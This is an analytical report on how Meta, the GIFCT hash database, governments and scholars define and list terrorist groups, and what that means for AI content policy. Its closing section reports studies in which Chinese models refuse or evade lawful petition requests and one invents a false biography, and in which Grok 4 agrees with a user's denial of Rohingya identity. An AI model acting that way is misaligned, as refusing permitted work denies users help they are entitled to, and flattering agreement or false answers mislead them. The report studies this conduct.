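Tier 2 contains armed groups that fight soldiers or other armed groups in a war without deliberately targeting civilians. It also contains groups that threaten or prepare for violence, and some that repeatedly spread hatred but fall short of Tier 1. Meta can also put a group in Tier 2 for a pattern of attacks that seriously damage infrastructure without hurting anyone. That nearly describes Palestine Action, if an arms factory counts as infrastructure. But since the American sanctions of August 2026, the group has belonged in Tier 1 with al-Qaida, regardless of how Meta would have classified it.

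### Glorification, support and unclear references

No listed group may have an account or page. The tier determines what other people may say about it.

Meta removes "glorification" of groups in both tiers. It defines glorification as defending a group's violence or hatred as acceptable, celebrating it as an achievement, or wishing to join. One of its examples is a post stating that the militant group Hizbul Mujahideen "is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir". Someone could write that sentence as a military assessment, although the word "free" suggests sympathy.

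"Support" includes raising money, sending goods and recruiting. Meta calls these material support and forbids them for both tiers. For Tier 1, it also forbids passing on a group's official messages or issuing a call to action on its behalf.

Meta's "unclear references" category applies to Tier 1 groups but not to Tier 2. It includes ambiguous jokes, pictures without captions, and positive remarks that do not glorify violence. Meta allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but it removes a post by default if the user hasn't made their intention clear. Someone who wrote that the doctors at a Hezbollah clinic had been kind to her mother could have her post removed, though she had neither praised violence nor asked for money.

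### The list The Intercept published

In 2021 The Intercept reproduced the full list, which then contained more than 4,000 people and groups. Facebook sorted them into five categories and, at that time, three tiers.

| Category in 2021 | Reported size | Who was mostly in it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | About 70% of Tier 1, including over 1,000 groups | Middle Eastern and South Asian groups and individuals |
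| Hate | Nearly 500 groups | More than 250 white supremacist groups, among others |
| Crime | No count given | American street gangs and Latin American drug cartels |
| Militarised social movements | About 900 groups, according to Facebook | Right-wing American militias |
| Violent non-state actors | No count given | Armed rebels, including many factions in Syria's civil war |

Only a few dozen of the listed terrorist groups were based in North America or Western Europe. Nearly 1,000 terrorism entries cited the official American list of global terrorists as their source, and many included passport or phone numbers from it.

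By copying the sanctions, Facebook also copied the foreign policy aims behind them. The Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company and a British aid organisation for Palestinians were in the same tier as the Somali militants of al-Shabab. The list also included Joseph Goebbels, Benito Mussolini, more than 200 musical acts, a medical university working on Iran's Covid vaccine, and a Kashmiri child soldier who had died at 14.

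Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, told The Intercept that the list seemed to create two systems, with the heaviest penalties falling on Muslim regions and communities. In 2021 users could freely discuss the militias in Tier 3, but could not praise even the peaceful activities of a Tier 1 group. Facebook replied that it assigned tiers by behaviour. It also pointed out that the UN, the EU and five Western governments had together designated only 13 white supremacist organisations, far fewer than Facebook had.

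That is a good answer to the charge that Facebook ignored the far right. But it does not explain the tractor company.

Long lists also lead to mistaken identity. In May 2021 Facebook deleted Palestinians' posts about events at Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Staff had apparently confused the mosque with a listed organisation that had "Al-Aqsa" in its name.

### Why Meta keeps the list secret

Facebook argued that publishing the list would endanger its employees and help banned groups get around the rules. Brian Fishman, then its counter-terrorism policy director, also mentioned legal risks. The Intercept reported that the company gave it no information about any specific threat to staff.

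The Oversight Board first objected to the list's secrecy in a case about a Nazi quotation. It has repeatedly asked Meta to publish the list, and Meta has declined. Meta did agree in June 2024 to link to the public American lists that its policy mentions, but it had not added the links when the Board ruled on the Syrian posts in October 2025. The Board has also asked Meta to explain how it chooses which symbols to ban. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still assessing whether it could.

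Keeping the list secret might delay a small group that doesn't know Meta has listed it, but the group will find out when its page disappears. Secrecy is harder to justify for names Meta takes from the American lists, because anyone can read those on a government website.

### The 2023 loosening

Until 2023, Meta banned almost all praise of Tier 1 groups. That year The Intercept obtained an internal memo in which Meta admitted that the ban had also led it to remove social and political discussion. An earlier audit commissioned by Meta had found that the company's rules stifled Palestinians' political speech.

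Meta replaced the ban on praise with the narrower ban on glorification, and told its reviewers to allow references to listed groups in 11 kinds of discussion. By October 2025 the internal guidance had grown slightly. According to the Oversight Board, it allowed references to listed groups in discussions of:

- elections
- the work of parliaments and governments
- ceasefires and other efforts to end conflicts
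- treaties and international agreements
- disaster response and humanitarian relief
- local community services
- human rights
- news
- law, including the legal treatment of attackers

It also allowed neutral description, fiction, criticism and satire. The mention of fiction is an improvement on 2021, when a moderator told The Intercept that a still from *Jojo Rabbit*, a comedy that mocks Hitler, could get a user banned.

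Meta's public rule leaves out most of these subjects, although Meta's separate explanation of the changes also mentions elections and peace agreements. Omitting local services matters most where a listed group collects the rubbish or runs the hospital. A notice of the Hezbollah clinic's opening hours would probably be acceptable if the user made the subject clear. The 2023 memo put "the onus" on users to prove that their posts belonged in a permitted category.

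The examples in the guidance are hard to reconcile. The Intercept reports that, under the guidance, reviewers should treat it as glorification to argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not have happened without American aggression abroad. People can make this claim about causes without approving of the attacks. A model trained on this example might refuse to answer a standard history essay question.

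Meta has also made exceptions for particular groups. Critics contrast its treatment of Palestinian speech with its quick decision to allow praise of Ukraine's Azov Battalion, despite the unit's neo-Nazi sympathies. Meta later made an exemption for Syria's President al-Sharaa. It granted its newsworthiness allowance only 32 times in the year to June 2024.

Meta changed its test for delisting too. A group must have given up violence and hatred, must not be a symbol that others use to incite violence, and must not be on any of the American lists that Meta copies. In October 2025, Meta was considering whether to remove HTS from its list, but under its own test it could not do so until the last American listing of HTS ended in August 2026.

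### The word "antifa"

In spring 2026 Meta added a rule about the word "antifa" to its policy on violence and incitement. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* reports that Meta now treats a post containing the word as a possible violation if the post also contains a "content-level threat signal", meaning something Meta thinks implies violence.

Some signals are reasonable, such as a statement that the user will bring a weapon to an event. Others are much broader, such as a picture of a weapon, military language, a reference to arson, theft or vandalism, and a mention of past violence, including historic wars. A user who posted a photograph of an armed American soldier in Normandy in 1944 and called him "the original antifa" would be combining the word "antifa" with a picture of a weapon and a reference to a historic war. Penalties range from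 hiding a comment to banning the account.

When The Intercept asked about the rule, a Meta spokesperson pointed to a March transparency report. Meta had said there that it would remove QAnon and antifa content when combined with threat signals, but it did not explain what the signals were. QAnon is a right-wing conspiracy theory, so the rule did not target only the left. Meta did not answer when asked whether it had discussed the rule with the Trump administration.

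The rule followed Trump's antifa order, but Meta had acted against the movement before. In August 2020 Facebook removed some QAnon, militia and antifa groups, made others harder to find, and barred them from advertising and fundraising. Mother Jones (2020) questioned why antifa was included, because it attributed no deaths to the movement since 1994.

Meta's general rules already cover threats, and a threat to bring a gun to a rally is just as dangerous when the speaker doesn't mention antifa. The 2026 rule, though narrower than a ban on the word "antifa", therefore mostly affects people who write about antifascism and mention violence without threatening anyone. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with a classifier that scores text as suspicious when it contains both a political label and a violent word.

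### How the shared database works

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. It runs a database of "hashes", which are short digital fingerprints of images, videos and some documents.

A company that removes a terrorist image from its service can add the image's hash to the database. In the main method, software converts the image to grey, shrinks it to a standard size and applies a mathematical transform to produce the hash, a string of 256 ones and zeros. Similar images produce similar hashes, so another company's software can recognise a slightly altered copy by counting how many digits differ. Nobody can reconstruct the image from the hash. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, and a match does not automatically remove anything.

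The founders chose material for the database from groups on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list because there was no agreed international definition of terrorism, according to a review of the database's scope by GIFCT (2021). In practice, this meant mostly al-Qaida, the Taliban and ISIS. By July 2021, about 93% of the database's content came from entities on the UN list.

Because the UN list focused on jihadist groups, the database left out most far-right material. Many far-right attackers also act alone, so there is often no organisation to list. The 1,518-page document that Anders Breivik published before he murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 did not qualify. Neither did the manifestos of the man who attacked mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and the man who attacked a Walmart in El Paso later that year, although the El Paso attacker cited the Christchurch manifesto as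 an inspiration. The database also held only images and videos, and manifestos usually circulate as PDFs.

Consultants who assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights reported a widespread view that the narrow scope reflected bias in counter-terrorism. Raffish (2021), in *Defining the Delta Between Hashed Terrorist Content and All Terrorist Content*, noted that the UN list also omitted groups outside the far right, such as Peru's Shining Path and the Continuity IRA, and encouraged GIFCT to consider making its own list.

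### From a list to four tests

GIFCT expanded the database by adding rules about content rather than adopting a list of its own. After the Christchurch attacker livestreamed his killings in March 2019, members began sharing hashes of the footage, and GIFCT set up a procedure for sharing attackers' videos after later attacks. After the 2021 review, it expanded the database again to include manifestos and branded publications, such as neo-Nazi magazines that carry a group's logo.

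GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) set four tests for material that qualifies through neither the UN list nor one of these emergency procedures:

- The producer is not a government body.
- The material carries a logo, slogan or other sign of a violent extremist group, movement or ideology.
- The producer's core ideology advocates hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex.
- The material itself calls for civilian or vigilante violence.

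The last test is the most useful for a model specification because it covers the text as well as its producer. A neo-Nazi group's call to attack a synagogue would pass all four tests, but a soup recipe from the same group would fail the last one. The third test is narrower than it seems and might exclude leaflets from a communist guerrilla group that calls for the murder of landlords, because the group may hate landlords as a class without hating any race or religion.

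Content from UN-listed groups does not have to pass these tests. The database can therefore include a video because ISIS made it, while a neo-Nazi video normally has to pass the tests or come from an attack. This is a milder form of the unequal treatment that critics complained about in 2021.

### The database today, and the AI developers in it

According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of that year. They represented roughly 408,000 distinct items, including 329,000 images and 79,000 videos, but only about 200 texts.

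About 92% of the hashes had a label describing behaviour. About 76% of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. About 13% of all hashes were linked to particular attacks, mainly a 2022 murder in Udaipur, India, and the Christchurch shootings. The labels don't show an item's ideology, so we can't use them to measure how far the database has moved beyond jihadist material.

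Three quarters of the behavioural labels are for glorification, probably the category most open to disagreement. Companies can comment on each other's hashes, and nearly all the comments agree with the label. But only about 2% of hashes have any comment, so this agreement is weak evidence that the rest are labelled correctly.

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, the same year that X, formerly Twitter, left to focus on its own safety work. Google, Microsoft and Meta, which also develop AI, were already members. GIFCT's *Membership* page, last updated in September 2026, does not list OpenAI. GIFCT (2026) reports that by November the forum had 44 member companies and Meta was chairing its board.

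Developers that join GIFCT must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, but they decide what those words mean. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* explains that the forum relies on no single definition, and offers a map comparing 82 official ones. Developers can also join without using the database. GIFCT's 2025 report names the members that use it or are preparing to, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

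### What a model would refuse under Meta's policy

A model that copied Meta's policy would refuse to write a recruitment leaflet for an American Klan chapter, which a model following only the UN or American lists could write. It could help with the Jehovah's Witnesses' newsletter. It would refuse the appeal for Hezbollah's clinic, because raising money for any part of a listed group is material support. The shopkeeper in Michoacán would also have trouble getting help with his message to the cartel, because the payment would improve the cartel's finances.

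It would also refuse to write an essay defending Palestine Action's raids if it counted smashing equipment as violence. It could still write a history of the group or discuss the legal case against the British ban. It might write a short tribute to the Hezbollah clinic's nurses only if the user made clear that the subject was local health care, which few people would know to do when talking to a chatbot.

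### What carries over to a model that writes

Meta's distinction between material support and mere mention is useful for a model. Its permitted subjects are useful too, and a developer could publish them as examples and apply them without making users say which one fits their request. Meta removes unclear posts by default, but this makes less sense for a model, which can supply missing context itself. If the user's purpose is unclear, the model can still give an answer that would be acceptable as news or history.

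In other respects a model needs stricter rules than a social network, because a network hosts propaganda that others have written, while a model asked for a recruitment leaflet would write new propaganda and could tailor it to each reader. Meta's strictest rules, for Tier 1, also limit the sharing of existing messages. A developer has less reason to copy those limits, because a translation that the model gives to one person does not automatically reach an audience.

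Keeping the list secret would work even less well for a model than for Meta, because a user could ask for the same donation appeal on behalf of a hundred groups and work out much of the list from the refusals. Developers may also have Meta's problem with human reviewers. One moderator told The Intercept that staff had to predict what most of their colleagues would decide, because the company compared their decisions. If developers judge annotators the same way, a model may learn the most common guess about a group rather than the written rule.

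The rules on accounts and pages mainly concern hosting. The equivalent for an AI developer is deciding who may be a customer, which its usage policy can cover. The emergency procedure for attack videos also exists mainly to stop copies from spreading between services.

Hash matching has a small role in AI. A developer could use it to detect known manifestos or execution videos in users' uploads and in training data. It cannot detect a leaflet that a model has just written, because no earlier copy exists. Even a correct match would be a poor reason to refuse every request, since the person uploading a manifesto may be a researcher who wants it translated.

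## Where the definitions and lists agree and differ

The British, Russian and Chinese governments and Meta all count a political group's bombing of a crowded market as terrorism. They disagree about whether burning depots, ambushing soldiers or a government terrorising its own people also counts. Their lists differ even more than their definitions, because a definition only determines which groups they could list, and officials then choose among them.

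### The European Union's directive and regulation

A 2017 directive defines terrorism for most EU member states. It lists serious crimes, such as killing, hostage-taking and releasing dangerous substances, that count as terrorism if they may seriously damage a country or an international organisation. The offender must also aim to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation, or destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social structures. The offender needs no political motive, so a drug cartel could meet the definition.

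The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which has applied since June 2022, uses this definition for online material. It lets national authorities order a hosting company to remove terrorist content within an hour. The law firm Wiggin's *European Regulation on tackling the dissemination of terrorist content online* describes terrorist content as material that incites or solicits terrorist offences, gives instructions for them or invites people to join a terrorist group. Praise for an attack counts only if it advocates further attacks and creates a danger that someone will carry one out.

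The regulation protects material for education, journalism, art and research. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's rights agency (FRA), adds that the regulation does not equate radical or controversial opinions with terrorism. Whether a group on the EU's terrorist list wrote the material is an important factor but not a decisive one. Of the legal texts, the regulation is closest to what an AI developer needs, because its test is what a piece of writing could lead people to do.

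### What scholars mean by terrorism and extremism

Terrorism researcher Alex Schmid has spent decades asking colleagues what definition of terrorism they could agree on. His 2011 revised consensus definition describes terrorism as calculated political violence, mainly against civilians, committed for its psychological and propaganda effects. Unlike most government definitions, it includes illegal repression by states.

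In his 2018 book *Extremism*, the American researcher J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. In violent extremism, the hostile action is violence. Holding the belief is enough, so the definition covers a propagandist who has never hurt anyone and a government that preaches the murder of a minority. It probably would not cover Palestine Action, which wants to close an arms company and doesn't treat harming a rival people as necessary for its own survival. It might not cover guerrillas who would lay down their arms in return for a change of policy either.

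In a 2021 book also called *Extremism*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam separates extreme ideas, extreme methods and an extremist mindset, which includes a preoccupation with victimhood and a hatred of compromise. OpenAI's phrase "extremist agendas that promote violence" mixes ideas with methods. Cassam accepts that people can sometimes fight severe oppression violently without being extremists, so anyone applying his account has to judge whether the violence was justified. That judgment would be hard for a model to make, and a model could hardly identify someone's mindset from a one-line request.

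### The definitions by element

The table compares the main definitions. All define terrorism except the Russian law, which defines extremism. A dash means the definition has no specific rule on the point.

| Definition | Harm | Purpose | Motive | Property damage alone | Armed conflict | Protest | State actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution 1566 | Intent to kill or seriously injure, or hostage-taking | Terrorise or intimidate people, or compel a government | Any | No | – | – | – |
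| Saul (2026) | Death, serious injury or hostage-taking | Terrorise the public or unduly compel a government | Political or ideological | No | Lawful acts of war exempt | Exempt unless it intentionally kills or seriously injures | Military exempt when acting lawfully |
| United States ("terrorism") | Violence against noncombatants | – | Political | – | Attacks on combatants fall outside | – | Only subnational groups and clandestine agents count |
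| United Kingdom (2000) | Any of five kinds, including property damage | Influence a government or intimidate the public | Political, religious, racial or ideological | Yes, if serious | No exemption | No exemption | – |
| European Union (2017) | Serious crime that may seriously damage a country | Seriously intimidate, unduly compel or destabilise | Any | Yes, if extensive and likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss | Armed forces exempt | Controversial opinions exempt | Military exempt where other international law applies |
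| China (2016) | Violence, destruction or intimidation; "propositions" also count | Cause panic, endanger public safety or coerce the state | Political or ideological, among others | Yes | – | – | – |
| Russia (2002, extremism) | None necessary | Varies | Varies | No harm necessary | – | No general exemption | – |
| Meta | Death or serious harm to civilians or others not fighting, or an attempt at it | Coerce, intimidate or influence | Political, religious or ideological | No | Groups that fight only armed opponents go in a lower tier | – | Exempt |
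| Schmid (2011) | Violence, mainly against civilians | Psychological and propaganda effects | Political | – | Included as an illicit tactic | – | Included |

The other American test, "terrorist activity", also covers using a weapon to cause substantial damage to property. The British definition has affected speech. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a law student who had posted videos of insurgents attacking coalition troops. The court confirmed that the definition has no exception for attacks on soldiers in a war.

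Every definition in the table covers an attack in which a group outside government deliberately kills civilians for a political cause, in order to frighten the public or force a government to act. Even the Russian law covers it, because it counts terrorism as extremism. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 meets every definition, and so does a neo-Nazi's attack on a synagogue if he wants to terrorise Jews. Raids on arms factories, ambushes of soldiers and massacres by a regular army each fall outside at least one definition.

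Like Saul's definition, the shared core describes acts and doesn't settle which organisations are terrorist. Nearly any definition would cover the 2012 bombing in Burgas, Bulgaria, which killed five Israeli tourists and their driver. But even if Bulgarian investigators were right to blame Hezbollah's military wing, that doesn't settle whether Hezbollah's clinics count as part of a terrorist organisation.

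### Who is on which list

Cotter (2016), in *The Politics of the Terrorist Watch List*, points out that definitions of terrorism are so broad that they fit many violent groups that are not labeled terrorist. Officials can also go beyond a definition. In 2019 the United States listed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, part of a state's armed forces. HSToday's *When Terrorist Designations Become Political Weapons* calls this an extraordinary expansion of the designation system.

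Three well-known groups show how far the lists differ. The table gives the position in 2025, with the year of each listing.

| Group | UN | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas | No | 1997 | 2003 (armed wing 2001) | 2021 (armed wing 2001) | No |
| Hezbollah | No | 1997 | Military wing only, 2013 | 2019 (parts since 2001) | No |
| PKK | No | 1997 | 2002 | 2001 | No |

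The Western authorities disagree only about whether to list Hezbollah's civilian side. Russia's choices are hard to explain by ideology, since Russia has listed the Muslim Brotherhood since 2003 but receives delegations from Hamas, which grew out of the Brotherhood.

Listing procedures also vary. Tech Against Terrorism's *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023) compared ten countries, the EU and the UN. Only about half based their lists on their own legal definition of terrorism. Sweden had no list of its own, and France dissolved organisations instead of designating them. The EU reviewed its entries every six months and New Zealand every three years, while Britain had no fixed schedule.

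Appeals can make a large difference where they exist. By the time of the study, the UN's Ombudsperson had completed 93 cases, and petitioners had won 65 of them (70%). That doesn't mean most entries on the UN list are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to petition, and some petitioners had changed their ways since they were listed.

Tech Against Terrorism also found that most lists leaned heavily towards Islamist groups. Germany had banned many far-right organisations, but as "anti-constitutional" rather than terrorist, so a count of terrorist groups left them out. According to Búzás and Meier (2022), no Western country designated a white supremacist organisation until 2016. When they wrote, 5 of the 92 groups on the British list and 3 of the 28 on Australia's were white supremacist.

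The imbalance has shrunk a little. The EU listed its first far-right group, The Base, in 2024. Britain banned the Terrorgram Collective that year, and in July 2025 it banned two more groups with white supremacist or neo-Nazi views in the same order as Palestine Action. By contrast, the United States has mostly added cartels, gangs and left-wing groups since 2025.

A listing affects what companies remove. Tech Against Terrorism alerts platforms to material from groups that at least one government has designated. The platforms removed 94% of the Islamist material it reported but only 50% of the far-right material. The organisation thinks this is partly because governments agree less about far-right groups. A classifier trained on those removals would learn the same difference.

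### What predicts a listing

"Who Gets Designated a Terrorist and Why?" (2013), by the sociologist Colin Beck and his student Emily Miner, compared American, British and European terrorist lists with data on attacks up to 2008. Governments say they list groups that threaten them, but Beck explains in Pomona College Magazine's *Who Decides Who's a Terrorist?* (2015) that listings did not follow how active a group was. Groups were more likely to be listed if they attacked aircraft or Western allies, or were Islamist. Beck found no clear geopolitical interests behind the choices and thought officials made them ad hoc. But he also thought that the lists included most of the groups one would want on them, and that the odd decisions involved marginal cases.

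The fullest figures come from El Masri and Phillips (2021), in *Threat Perception, Policy Diffusion, and the Logic of Terrorist Group Designation*. They gathered data on 566 militant groups from 1970 to 2016, and recorded for each year whether a group was on the American, British, EU, Russian, Pakistani or Indian list. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of being listed when the others stay the same. Their coefficients for 2003 to 2016, when all six lists existed, translate into these odds of being on at least one list:

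| Characteristic | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Al-Qaida affiliate | 9.5 |
| ISIS affiliate | 8.9 |
| Attacks on aviation | 2.8 |
| Islamist ideology | 2.7 |
| Suicide attack that year | 2.0 (weak evidence) |
| Twice as many deaths | 1.1 |
| More shocking targets, such as civilians | No clear effect |

In El Masri and Phillips's model, Islamist ideology raised a group's odds of being listed, even after accounting for links to al-Qaida and ISIS. A group's death toll mattered surprisingly little. When they analyzed each list separately, an earlier American listing multiplied the odds of an EU listing by about 18 and the odds of a British, Russian or Pakistani listing by 4 to 7. It made no clear difference to the odds of an Indian listing.

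Governments do take danger into account. An attack inside Britain, Russia, Pakistan or India multiplied the odds of that country listing the group by at least 30. In *The Determinants of Terrorist Listing*, Lee and Tominaga (2024) studied 504 groups and 35 countries and similarly found that governments mostly listed groups that had attacked the listing country's interests. Governments also followed their allies' listings when a group posed no direct threat to them. A government's list is therefore a fairly good record of who has attacked that country, but a much poorer guide to who kills the most civilians worldwide.

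In *Explaining State Decisions to Label Violent Groups as "Terrorists"*, a master's thesis on 528 groups and nine lists, Dingiltepe (2018) found that religious groups and groups with more attacks were more likely to be listed. Alliances made no important difference, but the thesis measured whether a government was allied with the country under attack, while Lee and Tominaga looked at whether the government's allies had listed the group. *Seen Like a State* (2016) suggests that the United States is less likely to list a group that resembles a government, such as a secular movement that runs territory effectively and represents its people.

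The statistics have limits. El Masri and Phillips rated attacks on a three-point scale that gave shootings, assassinations and bombings the same top rating. Most armed groups use at least one of these, so the scale could hardly have shown whether brutality affected listing. They also counted a group again for every year it stayed on a list, which mixes the reasons for adding a group with the reasons for not removing it. When Britain lists a group after the United States does, it may be copying, giving in to pressure or relying on the same intelligence.

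These studies show that governments do not make their listing decisions independently of one another. This matters to a developer who wants to cover only groups that several governments have listed, because four listings may reflect one American decision that three other governments followed. The studies cannot show that a particular listing was wrong.

### Six Palestinian organisations

Allies sometimes refuse to follow each other's terrorist designations. On 22 October 2021 Israel designated six Palestinian civil society groups as terrorist organisations, saying they were part of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a militant group on the American and EU lists. Middle East Eye names the six as the human rights group Al-Haq, the prisoners' group Addameer, Defense for Children International – Palestine, the Bisan Centre for Research and Development, the Union of Agricultural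 Work Committees and the Union of Palestinian Women's Committees.

Several European governments funded or worked with these groups, so they had good reason to check the evidence against them. In July 2022 nine EU states, including Germany, France and Italy, said in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministries of Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland* (2022) that Israel had sent "no substantial information" to justify a change of policy. They said they would keep working with the six unless evidence appeared. After Israeli forces raided the groups' offices that August, the nine called the raids unacceptable in a second statement from the German Federal Foreign Office. Britain also kept working with some of the groups. It said in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* that the evidence was a matter for Israel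 and that Britain had its own criteria.

NGO Monitor, an Israeli organisation that scrutinises such groups, wrote to the nine ministers saying they had overlooked public evidence, including a Dutch investigation. The investigation found that some of the agricultural union's staff and board members also held positions in the PFLP, and the Dutch government stopped funding the union. But it found no evidence that money went to the PFLP or that the PFLP directed the union, and the Netherlands still signed the joint statement. Its position was consistent, since a group can employ militants without being run by them, though a donor might reasonably object to either.

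Nine European governments had found no case against Addameer, one of the six, but in June 2025 the US Treasury put it under terrorist sanctions for supporting the PFLP. An American company now has a legal reason not to write Addameer's fundraising letters.

A developer can't inspect secret intelligence, but it can find out whether governments that asked for the evidence were persuaded. A government's refusal to adopt an ally's designation may be more informative than another list with the same entry, because refusing takes some diplomatic effort and is unlikely to be automatic. If a user asks what Al-Haq is, a model that mentions Israel's designation should also mention the European response.

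### Broad wording, selective listing and slow delisting

People who complain about terrorist lists often run together three faults that need different remedies.

Some definitions are too broad, such as the Russian one behind the ban on Jehovah's Witnesses and, arguably, the British one behind the ban on Palestine Action. Narrower wording can fix this, but careful officials can't, because the definition does cover the people they act against.

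Selective listing is a different problem, because a government may have a sensible definition but apply it to some groups and not others. The long absence of white supremacists from Western lists is one example. The listing of the six Palestinian organisations is another if the European governments were right, since they disputed the evidence, not the definition of terrorism. Rewriting the definition would not have changed either case. Even a text that names no groups can be applied selectively. FRA concluded from interviews with 62 officials, company staff and outside experts that moderation of terrorist content in the EU can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. The interviews can't measure the size of that difference, but they are consistent with Tech Against Terrorism's removal figures.

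A listing that was right when it was made can become outdated because delisting is slow. Tech Against Terrorism found that governments often have no formal procedure for groups that have disbanded. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) fought the Colombian state for half a century, killing and kidnapping civilians. Lee and Tominaga report that Colombia's president asked the United States in 2016 to delist the group once a peace deal was in place, but it stayed on the American list until late 2021. By then, former FARC leaders had held seats in Colombia's Congress for three years. A model that strictly followed the list during those years would have refused to help their party draft a speech about the peace agreement.

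## How AI models answer about contested groups

There appears to be no published study of how models apply an extremism rule to groups whose status governments dispute, such as Hezbollah or the PKK. Researchers have instead tested answers about politicians, wars, territorial disputes and peaceful protest. In many of these tests, the answer depends on the country being asked about, the language of the prompt and the model's developer. But models differ widely, and some show little slant on the same questions.

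### Early tests on war deaths and politicians

Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They used Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli–Palestinian strikes, and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish–Kurdish ones. The model's estimates were about 27% lower in the attacker's language, plus or minus 11 points. The gap may have come from differences in news coverage between the languages rather than a judgment about who was right. OpenAI has long since replaced that model.

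In a larger study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked each of 19 models from late 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with simple requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. This avoids asking a model for its opinion, which often produces unstable answers.

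American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Both the developer's region and the language of the question affected the descriptions. However, we can't tell from a model's favourable description of a rebel leader whether it would write his recruitment leaflet.

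### Chinese models and requests about China

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while none of the other five refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

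Most of those models date from 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that isolates the effect of the country more cleanly. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as a petition, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused requests in English.

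| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a user detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers named Chinese cities instead, it declined and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. None of the requests involved violence, so a rule against violent extremism cannot explain these refusals. The American models' refusals are harder to interpret. These models may have refused because complying could endanger a user in China, but the experiment didn't test that.

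When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models refused outright less often but evaded more often. In about 23% of their political answers, they gave heavily qualified help, sent the user to official channels or otherwise avoided the task, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would have overstated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including the mass detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about the China-critical ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate dropped by 55 percentage points. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the requests about China-critical claims (83%) than of those about harmless ones (70%).

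Questions about territory produce similar results. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both Chinese and English, while MiniMax M2 scored five in Chinese and six in English.

These results cover protest, detention and sovereignty, not armed groups. A model that won't discuss the detention of Uyghurs might still describe the East Turkistan Islamic Movement accurately, or it might repeat the Chinese government's account of the group. These tests would not show which.

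### Grok and the Rohingya

A model can also adopt a government's view while appearing only to report it. In one scenario from *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), a user working on an aid assessment in Myanmar's Rakhine State used language that denied the identity of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. Grok 4 agreed with the user and called Rohingya identity "a point of contention", noting that Myanmar's government does not recognise the term.

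The statement about the government is true, but Grok's answer left out the same state's mass atrocities against the Rohingya, and so treated the persecutor's position as one reasonable side of a debate. Grok failed 60% of the study's scenarios involving coded language and ethnic slurs, while the best models failed none, so the skew is avoidable, at least when the scenario has a fairly clear right answer.

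### The Anti-Defamation League's definition

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has compared how chatbots handle extremist material. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. Human and AI evaluators scored how well the models detected and countered harmful claims. Claude scored highest, with 80 points out of 100, and Grok lowest, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The models generally did worst on extremist material.

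ADL scored the answers against its own categories. Its "extremist" category covers biases, narratives and conspiracy theories that appear in extremist movements across the political spectrum. The category concerns ideas more than violence, and it doesn't test whether a model would help an armed group. ADL also counts bias against Zionists or Zionism as antisemitism. People who regard anti-Zionism as a legitimate political position would presumably score some answers differently.

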